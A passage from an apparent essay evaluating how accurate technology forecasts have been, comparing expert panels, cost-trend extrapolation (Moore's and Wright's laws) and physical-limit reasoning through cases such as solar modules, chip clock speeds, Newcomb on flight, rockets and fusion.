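The 72% is not comparable with RAND's 16%, because a yes-or-no prediction has no window to miss. Somebody tossing a coin would get nine of the 18 right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty. The panel therefore probably had some skill, but the better comparison is with a forecaster who says that nothing will change. That forecaster's score depends on which five of the panel's predictions failed. It would be 14 out of 18, beating the panel, if all five were developments that the panel expected and that never came, but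 only four if all five were developments that the panel had ruled out.

Japan's surveys are much larger, but they have no comparison group. Roughly 70% of their topics came true at least in part, which shows that Japanese experts could list plausible developments. Nobody extended trends for the same topics or asked ordinary educated people about them, so we can't tell what the Delphi method added.

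Surveying experts repeatedly over decades may not correct a mistake about timing. Yokoo lists forecasts for a way to prevent cancer from spreading to other parts of the body. In 1977 the experts expected one in 1993. In 1982 they said 1999 or 2003, depending on the panel, and in 1987 they said 2002 or 2005. The 1992 survey gave 2007 or 2011. By the ninth survey, in 2009, the experts expected a drug by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032. The expected date stayed about 15 to 20 years away for more than three decades. Forecasts for a system to keep city traffic flowing smoothly also slipped, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth.

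A Delphi survey can reduce the influence of one person who holds an unusual opinion or dominates the discussion, but it has no obvious way to correct optimism that the whole field shares.

### Accuracy at longer horizons

In the 2013 study, accuracy fell sharply for forecasts more than ten years ahead, but the 2018 study found no decline between ten years and more than twenty. Both results could be right if accuracy falls quickly in the first decade and slowly afterwards, because every forecast in the 2018 sample was for at least ten years ahead.

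The flat hit rates in the 2018 study also conceal a loss of skill, because the 30% window widens with the horizon and makes a random guess more likely to succeed. In Mullins's calculation, the chance that a guess succeeds is

chance = (1 + 2 × 0.3 × horizon) ÷ 59

where 59 is the number of years over which the event might fall. The table applies this formula to each group, assuming that horizons are spread evenly within it and that the longest is 36 years.

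| Horizon | Forecasts | Hit rate | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 17% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% | 31% |

The ten-year forecasts succeeded nearly three times as often as random guesses would have, while forecasts for more than twenty years ahead barely did better than guesses. Muehlhauser's objection to random guessing as a baseline applies here too, but the window widens whatever the baseline. The forecasts also got worse when measured in years. Among those that came true, the longest-range forecasts missed their dates by about 3.3 years more on average than the shortest-range ones, although that difference was not statistically significant.

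The two studies do conflict on horizons of 11 to 20 years, where the hit rate was 14% in one and 33% in the other under the same 30% rule. The wider range of subjects in the 2018 study can't easily explain this, because its technology forecasts did slightly better than its forecasts as a whole. The choice of documents is a more likely cause, since Open Philanthropy picked the 2018 study's documents partly for their analytical rigor. If so, choosing different documents can change a hit rate by 19 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between quantitative trends and scenarios.

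In the Japanese surveys, topics that the experts expected soon came true more often than topics they expected later. This pattern would appear even if the experts were equally good at every horizon, because the assessors judged all the topics on the same day. By the end of 2009, a topic expected in 1995 had had 14 extra years to come true, while a topic expected in 2015 was not yet due.

### What remains of the ranking

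The best-supported finding is that quantitative trends predict dates better than expert opinion does. It appeared in all three studies, and Mullins cites older research with similar results. For example, Carbone and colleagues found in 1983 that quantitative forecasts became less accurate when experts reviewed and adjusted them. Kott and Perconti point out that most studies of forecast accuracy cover things such as company earnings and market sizes, often only a few years ahead. These studies are good evidence that people tend to make a sound projection worse, but weaker evidence about inventions that are decades away.

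The popular advice to combine data with expert judgement is therefore less secure than it sounds. New Space Economy gives this advice, citing a 2024 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, which says that such combinations are generally more successful. That may be true, particularly if the experts' job is to notice that a trend is about to break. But the 2018 study's seven forecasts from one farming report aren't enough to confirm it, and the experts in Carbone's study made the forecasts worse.

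The evidence for the lower rankings is much weaker. Models, qualitative trends and scenarios each scored between 30% and 41%, and Mullins found no significant difference between qualitative trends and either of the other two. The poor score for experts comes mostly from RAND's 1964 forecasts.

Even the differences that look real are of little help in judging a particular forecast. Mullins tried to predict the error in a forecast's date from its method, field, horizon and origin, using every combination of up to four attributes. Mullins would accept a formula only if it explained at least 80% of the variation in the errors, and none did. That threshold is very demanding, and a formula that explained 20% might still have been useful. But Mullins also plotted the errors against the attributes and saw no pattern. The 2012 study had failed to produce a working formula too.

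Forecasters often can't choose their method. They can extend a trend only if someone has been measuring the right quantity for long enough. In 1964, the RAND panel had no data series it could extend to predict when surgeons would implant artificial organs or when a computer would translate between languages. Even with a data series, forecasters still have to decide how many years of past data are enough and how far ahead to extend the line.

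## How far a technology trend can be extended

Forecasters who extend a cost trend usually follow one of two rules. The general form of Moore's law is that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. (Gordon Moore of Intel made the narrower prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years.) Wright's law, which goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

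Moore's law: cost after *t* years = cost today × e^(−*at*)

Wright's law: cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−*b*)

The forecaster estimates *a* or *b* from past data. Doubling cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) puts *b* at 0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling cuts the price by about 23%. Cumulative production doubled roughly every 2.2 years over the four decades studied, which implies a price fall of 11% a year. Fitting Moore's law directly to the prices gives the same figure.

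The two rules agree here because, as Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with *a* = *b* × *g* when cumulative production grows at a steady exponential rate *g*. Their forecasts differ only when that growth rate changes. If a subsidy made solar production grow faster, prices would fall faster under Wright's law but not under Moore's. That makes Wright's law more useful for policy, provided that higher production lowers costs. Some of the correlation could instead arise because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

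### Testing the rules on past data

Researchers test these rules by hindcasting. They pick a year in the past, fit a rule to the data up to then, forecast the later costs and measure the error. The forecasts are numerical, so nobody has to interpret vague wording to score them. A long data series can supply hundreds of forecasts, though forecasts of the same technology overlap and are far from independent.

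In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six rules for predicting costs on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule based on annual production did worse at short horizons. Another rule, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. The error was the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and actual cost, and its square root grew by about 0.025 for each extra year of horizon. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between rules, so the choice between Moore's and Wright's laws matters less to a forecast than which technology it concerns.

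Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison between the two laws on 51 technologies. An earlier study had found Wright's law vastly superior, but they found it only slightly better, even though they gave it the true production figures for the years it was forecasting. A forecaster who doesn't know future production therefore loses little accuracy by using Moore's law, at least while production keeps growing steadily.

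Farmer and Lafond (2015) focused on the size of forecast errors in *How predictable is technological progress?* From 66 technologies, they selected the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then made 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead, each using six years of data. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but few of the data series were long enough to test this well.

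These results probably make trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at each whole series, including the years being forecast, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The data also come from technologies that somebody thought worth tracking, and Lafond and colleagues warn that this probably creates a strong sample bias. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The hindcasts are good evidence that costs which have been falling for years usually keep falling, but much weaker evidence about a new technology whose costs have barely begun to fall.

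### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost.

Suppose the yearly shocks have variance *K*², and a forecaster uses *m* past yearly changes to forecast *t* years ahead. The future shocks alone make the forecast uncertain. There will be *t* of them, and the variances of independent shocks add up, so they contribute *K*²*t*. The forecaster has also estimated the drift imperfectly. An average of *m* changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecast repeats the same mistake every year for *t* years. That multiplies the error by *t* and its variance by *t*². The total is

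variance of the error = *K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

For a ten-year forecast based on 30 yearly changes, the part in brackets is 10 + 100/30, or 13.3. With six yearly changes it is 10 + 100/6, or 26.7, twice as much. For solar modules, *K* is about 0.15, so with the longer record the 95% range for the price in ten years runs from about a third of the central forecast to three times as much. The shorter record widens that range to between about a fifth of the central forecast and 4.6 times as much.

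Random future changes and error in the estimated drift, or average yearly change, contribute equally to a forecast's variance when the forecast covers as many years as the record. In longer forecasts, the drift error contributes more. In a 20-year forecast from six yearly changes, it accounts for more than three quarters of the variance.

Forecasts from short series are less reliable, partly because the average yearly change depends only on the first and last costs in the series. If the first year's cost was 16% above normal, a ten-year forecast would be about 22% too low with six yearly changes, but only 5% too low with 30. The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same few years, and a calm period will make the technology's costs look more predictable than they are. When Farmer and Lafond allow for this, the expected squared error, measured against the estimated *K*, is about three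 times as large with six changes as with 30.

The real squared errors were about twice what this formula predicts, apparently because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. Correcting for that widens the ten-year range for solar modules to a factor of about four either way if the forecast is based on 30 yearly changes, and about seven if it is based on six. The errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond increased the record from four yearly changes to 16, which suggests that most of these technologies improved at a fairly stable rate. The rate may be less stable over longer spans. Nagy and colleagues cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially, which gives some support to Kurzweil's accelerating curves, and they suspect that Moore's law is a good approximation only over short periods.

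### Is information technology steadier?

Albright thought that forecasts about computers had come true because computing followed a steady trend. Cost data allow a partial test of this explanation. Nagy and colleagues found that information technology improved faster than other fields but otherwise followed the same kind of curve. Its progress was not especially smooth. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks to their costs.

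Still, the date when a technology will reach a given cost is easier to predict if it improves quickly. Dividing the typical cost error by the drift, the average yearly rate of improvement, gives roughly how many years early or late the technology will reach that cost. The figures below apply the simple formula to estimates by Lafond and colleagues, for ten-year forecasts based on 30 yearly changes.

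| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical error in cost | Typical error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | Factor of 2.4 | 1.8 years |
| Geothermal electricity | 5% | Factor of 1.1 | 1.6 years |
| Solar modules | 11% | Factor of 1.7 | 4.6 years |
| Primary aluminum | 2% | Factor of 1.3 | 13 years |

A forecaster could predict aluminum's future cost much more accurately than that of transistors, but would be much worse at predicting when aluminum will reach a particular cost. Dates are generally easier to predict for fast-improving technologies, although a slow trend can also give good dates if it is as steady as that of geothermal electricity. The relation Farmer and Lafond found between speed and volatility implies a typical date error of about three years for a technology improving as fast as transistors, and about six years for one improving by 2% a year. Albright's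 explanation is therefore partly right, but speed matters at least as much as steadiness.

### Experts, models and the price of solar power

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. Some came from expert elicitations, in which specialists give a range of likely costs, and the others came from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead.

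The models did better than the experts, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre with ties to one of the researchers. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the true cost much more often, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods were too pessimistic, with medians above the true cost in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is that policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are far from independent. Meng and colleagues also warn against concluding that models generally beat experts.

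The experts' main fault was overconfidence, since their forecast ranges were generally narrower than the models'. They also revised their forecasts quickly when costs fell. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind power specialists surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half of what specialists had predicted five years earlier.

Extending the long-run trend would have predicted the cost of solar power better than most expert projections did. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, made by nine teams whose models help guide climate policy. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, that was a fall of 80% rather than the 23% implied by the average projection, which put the 2020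 cost nearly four times too high. Extending the long-run trend of about 10% a year would also have overestimated the 2020 cost, but by a factor of less than two.

The teams did not intend their projections as forecasts, and many used Wright's law. They also added limits on how quickly solar power could spread and "floor costs" below which the price could never fall. The real price repeatedly fell below these floors. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors and leave them out. That is reasonable for solar power so far, but a floor may still exist.

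When researchers tested their own forecasting method on past data, in what are called hindcasts, most of the later costs of solar power, wind power and batteries fell inside the forecasts' 95% ranges. The forecasts were less accurate for electrolyzers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen, because the record was short and volatile. *The structure of technological learning* identifies another problem with electrolyzers. Forecasters have to decide whether experience in one country or with one design lowers costs elsewhere, and reasonable choices lead to very different projections. The hindcasts also used actual later production figures, which someone making a real forecast with Wright's law would have to predict too.

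Forecasts published in advance are a better test. Farmer and Lafond predicted in 2015 that solar modules, which cost $0.82 a watt in 2013, would keep getting cheaper by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. For 2024, their formula gives a central forecast of 27 cents in 2013 dollars and a 95% range from 6 cents to about $1.24. By the end of 2024, modules were selling on the world market for around 10 cents a watt, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars, which is near the bottom of that range. Some of the drop may not last, because manufacturers had built too many factories and many were selling at a loss. Other forecasters have been slow to adjust, and *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) still describes many solar and battery projections as too pessimistic.

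### Trends that broke

In 1989 Intel's new 486 processor ran at 25 megahertz, or 25 million cycles a second. By late 2004 Intel sold a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 150 times as fast. Clock speed had grown by about 40% a year, and another 20 years at that rate would have brought it to roughly 3,000 gigahertz. In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

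The forecast would have been too high even with error bars. If clock speed had been as volatile as is typical for a technology improving that fast, Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula would have given a 95% range for 2024 that started at around 20 gigahertz. The formula allows for random variation and for error in estimating the trend, but it assumes that the same process will continue. Farmer and Lafond point out that some of their 53 technologies did have breaks and that the errors they measured include these, but an average over many technologies can't show which trend is about to stop.

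Engineers could foresee the slowdown in chip speeds from rising heat, though little in the speed figures themselves pointed to it. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, told a conference that if chips continued on their current path, they would soon produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. This fits with Luu's memory that undergraduates were learning about the coming slowdown. Yet the number of transistors on a chip, which had risen alongside speed for decades, kept rising after the speed trend broke. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a study that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts for the next four years fell inside the forecast range.

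The growth in airliner speeds had stopped in a similar way half a century earlier. The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometers an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 950. Another 40 years of the same growth would have taken passengers past 6,000 kilometers an hour by 1998, but today's airliners cruise at about 900. Engineers in 1958 knew that drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so there was a warning in this case too, but it was harder to interpret because faster flight was possible. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned a lot of fuel for each passenger, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. To foresee that speeds would stop rising, a forecaster had to judge what airlines would pay for and what people on the ground would tolerate.

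The expected fall in the cost of nuclear power never really came. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose by a factor of two or three after the first commercial plants, and that for several decades forecasts of it were too low by a factor of about three. General Electric and Westinghouse lost heavily on about a dozen plants they sold at low fixed prices in the mid-1960s, so those prices, which gave early buyers some reason for optimism, were a poor guide to what a plant cost to build. Rapid growth was also a poor guide to future costs. Way and colleagues note that nuclear power spread in the 1970s about as fast as solar power has recently, but its cost did not fall steadily as solar's has.

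Breaking a cost into its parts can reveal some limits in advance. Farmer and Lafond, citing work related to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), note that the cost of building coal plants fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. Even if construction had kept getting cheaper, fuel would have limited the savings, because coal makes up about 40% of the cost of the electricity and its price has shown no long-term trend. If the fuel cost stays the same, free construction and operation could cut the total by at most 60%. Plants could burn less coal per unit of electricity, but they already convert about a third of its energy, so even doubling that share would only halve the fuel cost.

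A product's design may be another warning sign. Factories make solar modules by the million, while a nuclear plant is a huge project that builders adapt to each site. Meng and colleagues find that the models forecast lower costs in 2030 for more modular technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much customization it needs, instead of forecasting costs. Researchers then convert the ratings into a likely rate of improvement. When they checked the method on solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs. This is promising, but they made the check after the costs were known, and all three technologies had become cheaper. The method would be more convincing if it also identified technologies that failed to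 get cheaper.

These warnings are easy to recognize in hindsight. People also warned that solar prices would soon stop falling, and anyone who believed them made a worse forecast than someone who assumed the trend would continue. A good warning should at least include what will stop the trend and roughly when, as the one about heat did.

### From a lower cost to a new use

A forecast that something will become cheaper is often used to predict what people will do with it, and the hindcasts don't test that second prediction. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the cost of a part will fall far enough by a certain date, but only 40% sure that cheap parts are all a new product needs. The forecaster should then give the product a 36% chance (ignoring other ways it might succeed), however well the cost trend has held up in the past.

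Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules, but cautioned that the full cost of solar electricity also depends on sunshine, interest rates, local installation costs and, as solar power's share grows, storage. The cost of the other parts of a solar power system had not fallen as fast as the cost of modules. They also extended the growth in solar energy use and found that, if it continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They described this as a simple extrapolation without good error estimates and said that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path.

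That caution was justified. On their trend line, solar would have supplied about 8% of the world's energy in 2024. Its actual share was closer to 3%, since it supplied about 7% of the world's electricity and generating electricity uses around 40% of all energy. Module prices had fallen faster than expected, but solar use had grown more slowly. Even so, the simple extrapolation was a useful answer to people who thought solar power would never matter.

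DNA sequencing is a more extreme case. In Farmer and Lafond's data, its cost fell by more than half each year on average, faster than that of any other technology on their list. Someone who extended that trend could have predicted when reading a patient's genome would become affordable, but not how many diseases doctors would be able to treat as a result. That depends on understanding biology and running drug trials, neither of which was getting cheaper nearly as fast. Forecasters face the same problem when they use the falling cost of computing, or rising test scores, to predict what AI systems will do in the world.

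## What physical limits can and cannot predict

Intel's engineers could tell that clock speeds would stop rising because they knew how much heat faster chips gave off. This is physical-constraint reasoning, which means forecasting from what physical law and known engineering limits allow, forbid or require. Forecasters have used it to rule technologies out, to show that something nobody had built was possible, and to estimate when a technology would arrive. It seems to work fairly well for judging what is possible but badly for predicting dates.

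Nobody seems to have scored a large collection of forecasts based on physical limits, so the evidence is a handful of famous cases, which are a biased sample. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. That judgment has held for 250 years, so people who collect failed predictions have no reason to mention it. They often cite the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against powered flight eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

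### Lasers and electromagnetic guns

Kott and Perconti's list of military forecasts is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because some of the forecasters disagreed about the same weapons in the same year. Michael O'Hanlon, a defense analyst at the Brookings Institution, worked from basic physics, the engineering literature and conversations with experts at weapons laboratories. Ralph Peters made his forecasts in an adventure novel, and Richard Newman compiled other people's forecasts for a news magazine.

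| Forecast for 2020 | Author | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No laser weapons on ground or air platforms | O'Hanlon | Small lasers on some ground vehicles |
| Combat aircraft with lasers that can destroy other aircraft | Peters, Newman | None in service |
| No electromagnetic guns on ground or air platforms | O'Hanlon | None in service |
| An electromagnetic gun on a flying gunship | Peters | None in service |

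Both laser forecasts were probably wrong, even though they look like opposites. O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, reports that small lasers had gone into use on ground vehicles. Kott and Perconti counted even experimental use, so O'Hanlon's forecast failed by their rule. Peters's forecast probably failed too, because the United States had cancelled its Airborne Laser, a missile-defense weapon on a converted airliner, and did not expect a prototype laser for fighter jets until 2021. O'Hanlon was right about electromagnetic guns, and Peters was wrong.

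That gives O'Hanlon one out of two and his rivals none. The assessors, Kott and Perconti, may have been harsher on him. They published no ratings for individual statements, only an average of 0.50 for the nine about weapons against visible targets, or about 4.5 points in total. Four of the nine are fairly conventional, such as laser-guided tank rounds and guns that find their own targets. If those four got full marks, the other five, including both of O'Hanlon's, got about half a point between them. Other combinations of marks would give the same total, so this is only a hint.

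O'Hanlon was also judging what engineers could finish by 2020, and no law of physics forbids laser weapons or electromagnetic guns. The United States put its first operational directed-energy weapon on a ship in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service, and The Defense Post's *Seven Laser Weapons That Defined the Defense Landscape in 2025* describes armed forces moving lasers out of the laboratory and closer to the front line. The US Navy proposed suspending work on its electromagnetic gun in 2021, but a later I-Connect007 column reports plans to put such guns on new battleships.

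Another of his negative forecasts, that networks would lack the capacity to distribute imagery on the battlefield, failed badly. Within a few years, American troops were watching live drone video on portable receivers. Networks did have this limit in the 1990s, but they were improving very fast.

### O'Hanlon's review of all 29 forecasts

In his 2000 book, O'Hanlon sorted 29 military technologies by how much he expected them to advance in twenty years. "Moderate" meant improving by up to roughly 20%, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100%, and "revolutionary" meant making entirely new tasks possible. In 2018 he gave himself an A-minus and published revised ratings.

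| Forecast in 2000 | Technologies | Same rating in 2018 | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | – | 2 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | – |

The A-minus looks generous, since only 19 of O'Hanlon's 29 original ratings matched his revised ones. His revised ratings put 24 of the technologies at "moderate," so a forecaster who had rated all 29 "moderate" would have scored higher. But that forecaster would have missed computer hardware and software, which O'Hanlon correctly identified as the two revolutions.

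His pessimistic forecasts were much more accurate than his optimistic ones. Of the technologies he expected to advance only moderately, 89% did so, but seven of the ten he expected to advance further also made only moderate progress. His analysis therefore added some information, though less than the 89% suggests. He also says he failed to foresee that computers would make armed forces so vulnerable to cyberattack, and that combining cheap processors with miniature parts would advance robotics so much. He had studied each technology separately, so his method could easily miss what several of them would do together.

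O'Hanlon credits much of his success to the slow pace of weapons development. Someone who visits the laboratories today can see most of what armies will have in two decades. This method is sensible, but it relies on long development cycles rather than on physics, so it would work much less well for software.

### Newcomb and the flying machine

Newcomb thought he had nearly proved that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air (reprinted in Today in Science History). In 1901 he had predicted that the first successful flyer would carry "nothing heavier than an insect" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Down to Earth*, 2009).

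His main argument starts from a fact about size. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the argument, explains that when a machine is enlarged without changing its design, its weight grows as the cube of its length, but its wing area grows only as the square. A machine twice as long weighs eight times as much but has four times the wing area, so each square meter of wing has to hold up twice the weight.

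Lift also depends on speed, however:

lift ∝ wing area × speed²

The larger machine can fly if it goes √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster. If its shape stays the same, it also needs about 41% more power for each kilogram it weighs. The size argument therefore sets a minimum for the engine's power per kilogram, not a maximum size for aircraft. Petrol engines were quickly getting lighter, and the Wrights flew with one that produced about 12 horsepower.

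Newcomb's other argument was about landing. In an October 1903 article quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he imagined an aeroplane moving at several hundred feet per second and asked how it could ever stop, since it would fall once it lost speed. He assumed that the pilot must stop in the air, but pilots land while still moving and stop on the ground, as glider pilots had been doing since the 1890s. He also overestimated the speed needed to fly, which was only about 45 feet per second for the Wrights' machine.

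Newcomb thought people might eventually fly, but in *Is the Airship Coming?* he made this depend on new scientific discoveries. In 1903 he thought the twentieth century would quite likely reveal natural forces that could carry people between continents. He mistakenly thought engineers needed new physics, when they needed a better engine and better steering. To prove that flight required new physics, he would have had to rule out every possible design without it, and he had considered only a few. By 1911 Harry Atwood had flown from St. Louis to New York, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* reminded readers of Newcomb's verdict.

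### Bush and the intercontinental missile

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, predicted in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years. The Soviet Union successfully tested one in August 1957. *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (Kott, 2019) cites Bush's prediction as a well-known example of a bad forecast.

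Bush had good reasons to doubt that a rocket could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and hit a particular city. Germany's V-2 rocket carried about a tonne for roughly 300 kilometers and often missed its target by several kilometers. The atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki weighed more than four and a half tonnes.

The assumption about accuracy failed because bombs became more powerful. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows roughly as the cube root of the bomb's energy. A hydrogen bomb with 50 times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb does similar damage almost four times as far away, so a missile carrying it can miss by much more. American designers relaxed their accuracy requirement in the 1950s for this reason, and lighter warheads let them build a smaller rocket. Bush also underestimated how large a rocket a government would pay for. Soviet engineers designed their rocket for a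 warhead of more than five tonnes, which was heavier than the Nagasaki bomb.

Bush's forecast was about timing. Twelve years might count as "many years", but his forecast was bad advice for anyone planning a defense programme that would take about that long.

### Showing that something is possible

In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton argued that no rocket could reach the Moon. He pointed out that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. Both figures are about right, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because a rocket leaves nearly all of its fuel behind.

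The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had already worked out what a rocket could do. His equation, which he published in 1903, the year of Newcomb's article on flight, is

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

A rocket needs a velocity change of about 9.4 kilometers per second to reach low orbit, including losses to gravity and air resistance. The table shows how much a single-stage rocket would have to weigh at launch for each kilogram that reaches orbit, counting its empty tanks and engines as part of that kilogram.

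| Fuel | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Launch mass per kilogram in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Black powder | 1.0 | 12,000 kg |
| Alcohol and oxygen (V-2) | 2.1 | 88 kg |
| Kerosene and oxygen | 3.3 | 17 kg |
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 4.4 | 8.5 kg |

Black powder is far too weak to put a rocket into orbit. A single-stage kerosene rocket would reach orbit with about 6% of its launch mass left, so it also fails if its tanks and engines take up 10%. With two stages, each has to provide only 4.7 kilometers a second, which leaves 24% of its starting mass, or 14% after subtracting its tanks and engines. The first stage can therefore carry a second stage and cargo that make up 14% of the launch mass. The cargo is 14% of that, or about 2% of the launch mass, so a 300-tonne rocket could put about six tonnes into orbit.

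This reasoning is stronger than Newcomb's because one workable design is enough to show that something is possible. Tsiolkovsky proposed burning hydrogen and oxygen, which chemists could already liquefy. But his equation did not cover pumps, guidance or funding, and the first satellite did not fly until 1957, 54 years later.

Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, from 1945, had a similar strength and a similar weakness. A satellite's orbital period depends on its distance from the Earth:

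distance from the Earth's center = (*GMT*² ÷ 4π²)^(1/3)

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Earth's mass and *T* is the period. If the period equals one rotation of the Earth, the orbit's radius is about 42,000 kilometers, which puts the satellite about 36,000 kilometers above the ground. A satellite circling the equator at that height appears to stay still in the sky, and Clarke showed that three of them could relay radio signals to nearly the whole world.

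Clarke thought such a satellite was perhaps half a century away, but the first one was relaying television by 1964. The forecast would count as a miss under Mullins's 30% window, which doesn't open until 1980. Clarke also imagined crews living on the stations, partly because someone would have to replace burned-out radio valves. The transistor, invented in 1947, removed that need. Clarke was right about the orbit and the coverage, which depend only on physics and geometry, but wrong about the equipment and the date.

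### Fusion power and space settlements

Physicists have known since the 1930s that fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, powers the Sun, and the hydrogen bomb showed in 1952 that people could release fusion energy too. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control it within two decades. In December 2022 an experiment got more energy from fusion than its lasers delivered to the fuel for the first time. Even then, the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fuel released.

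Part of the delay came from hot gas escaping from magnetic fields in ways that Bhabha's generation had not expected. But theory also provides a fairly clear target. To keep a reaction going, the product of the fuel's density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat must be high enough. From the late 1960s to the late 1990s, researchers raised that product by a factor of about 10,000, doubling it roughly every 2.3 years. They were then within a factor of ten of what a power plant needs. If the trend had continued, a reactor would have reached that level by the mid-2000s.

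The trend stopped because the next step was a much larger machine. The countries building ITER, an international reactor in France, have spent many billions of euros on it, and their 2024 schedule put full fusion operation in 2039. A 1976 US government plan had allowed for this problem by making separate forecasts for five levels of spending. It projected a demonstration plant around 1990 at the highest level and no plant at the lowest. Actual spending fell below even the lowest level in the 1980s, so the plan's forecast was arguably correct.

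Money and demand mattered even more for the space settlements proposed by Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton. He envisioned rotating cylinders whose spin would hold people against the inner wall. The mechanics are sound. A cylinder with a radius of 3.2 kilometers would imitate Earth's gravity by turning about once every two minutes. In 1974 O'Neill thought a first settlement of 10,000 people could exist as early as 1988. He later expected settlers to pay their way by building solar power stations in orbit and selling the electricity to Earth.

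O'Neill was relying on cheap launches that never came. NASA had hoped to fly its space shuttle dozens of times a year for about $10 million a flight, but flew it 135 times in thirty years at an average cost of more than a billion dollars a flight. In 2018 O'Hanlon found that launching a pound of cargo still cost about as much as in the Apollo era. Nor was any customer willing to buy electricity from orbit at the price O'Neill's plan would have required. O'Neill had carefully checked whether a settlement would work, but not whether anyone would need one by 2010.

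### Failures of nerve and imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke sorted failed predictions into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for vital ones that are still undiscovered. Newcomb and Bush are among Clarke's examples of failed nerve. The philosopher Auguste Comte's imagination failed when he wrote in 1835 that people would never learn what stars are made of. Within about 25 years, chemists were working it out from starlight.

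Newcomb fits Clarke's "failure of nerve" fairly well, since gliders had already shown how to land. Bush is harder to classify. Nobody knew how to build a practical hydrogen bomb until 1951, so his error was partly a failure of imagination by Clarke's definition. But the Soviet rocket could have lifted the older, heavier kind of bomb, so Bush could have seen from the facts of 1945 that a big enough rocket was possible.

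Clarke's scheme explains only predictions that were too pessimistic. It does not account for Bhabha or O'Neill, who had plenty of nerve and imagination and were still wrong. Clarke also concluded from the failures he collected that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. But he had no count of the times such scientists were right.

### When a limit improves a trend forecast

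A physical limit is useful for extending a trend if the trend will reach it before the forecast's target date. For a quantity that doubles regularly,

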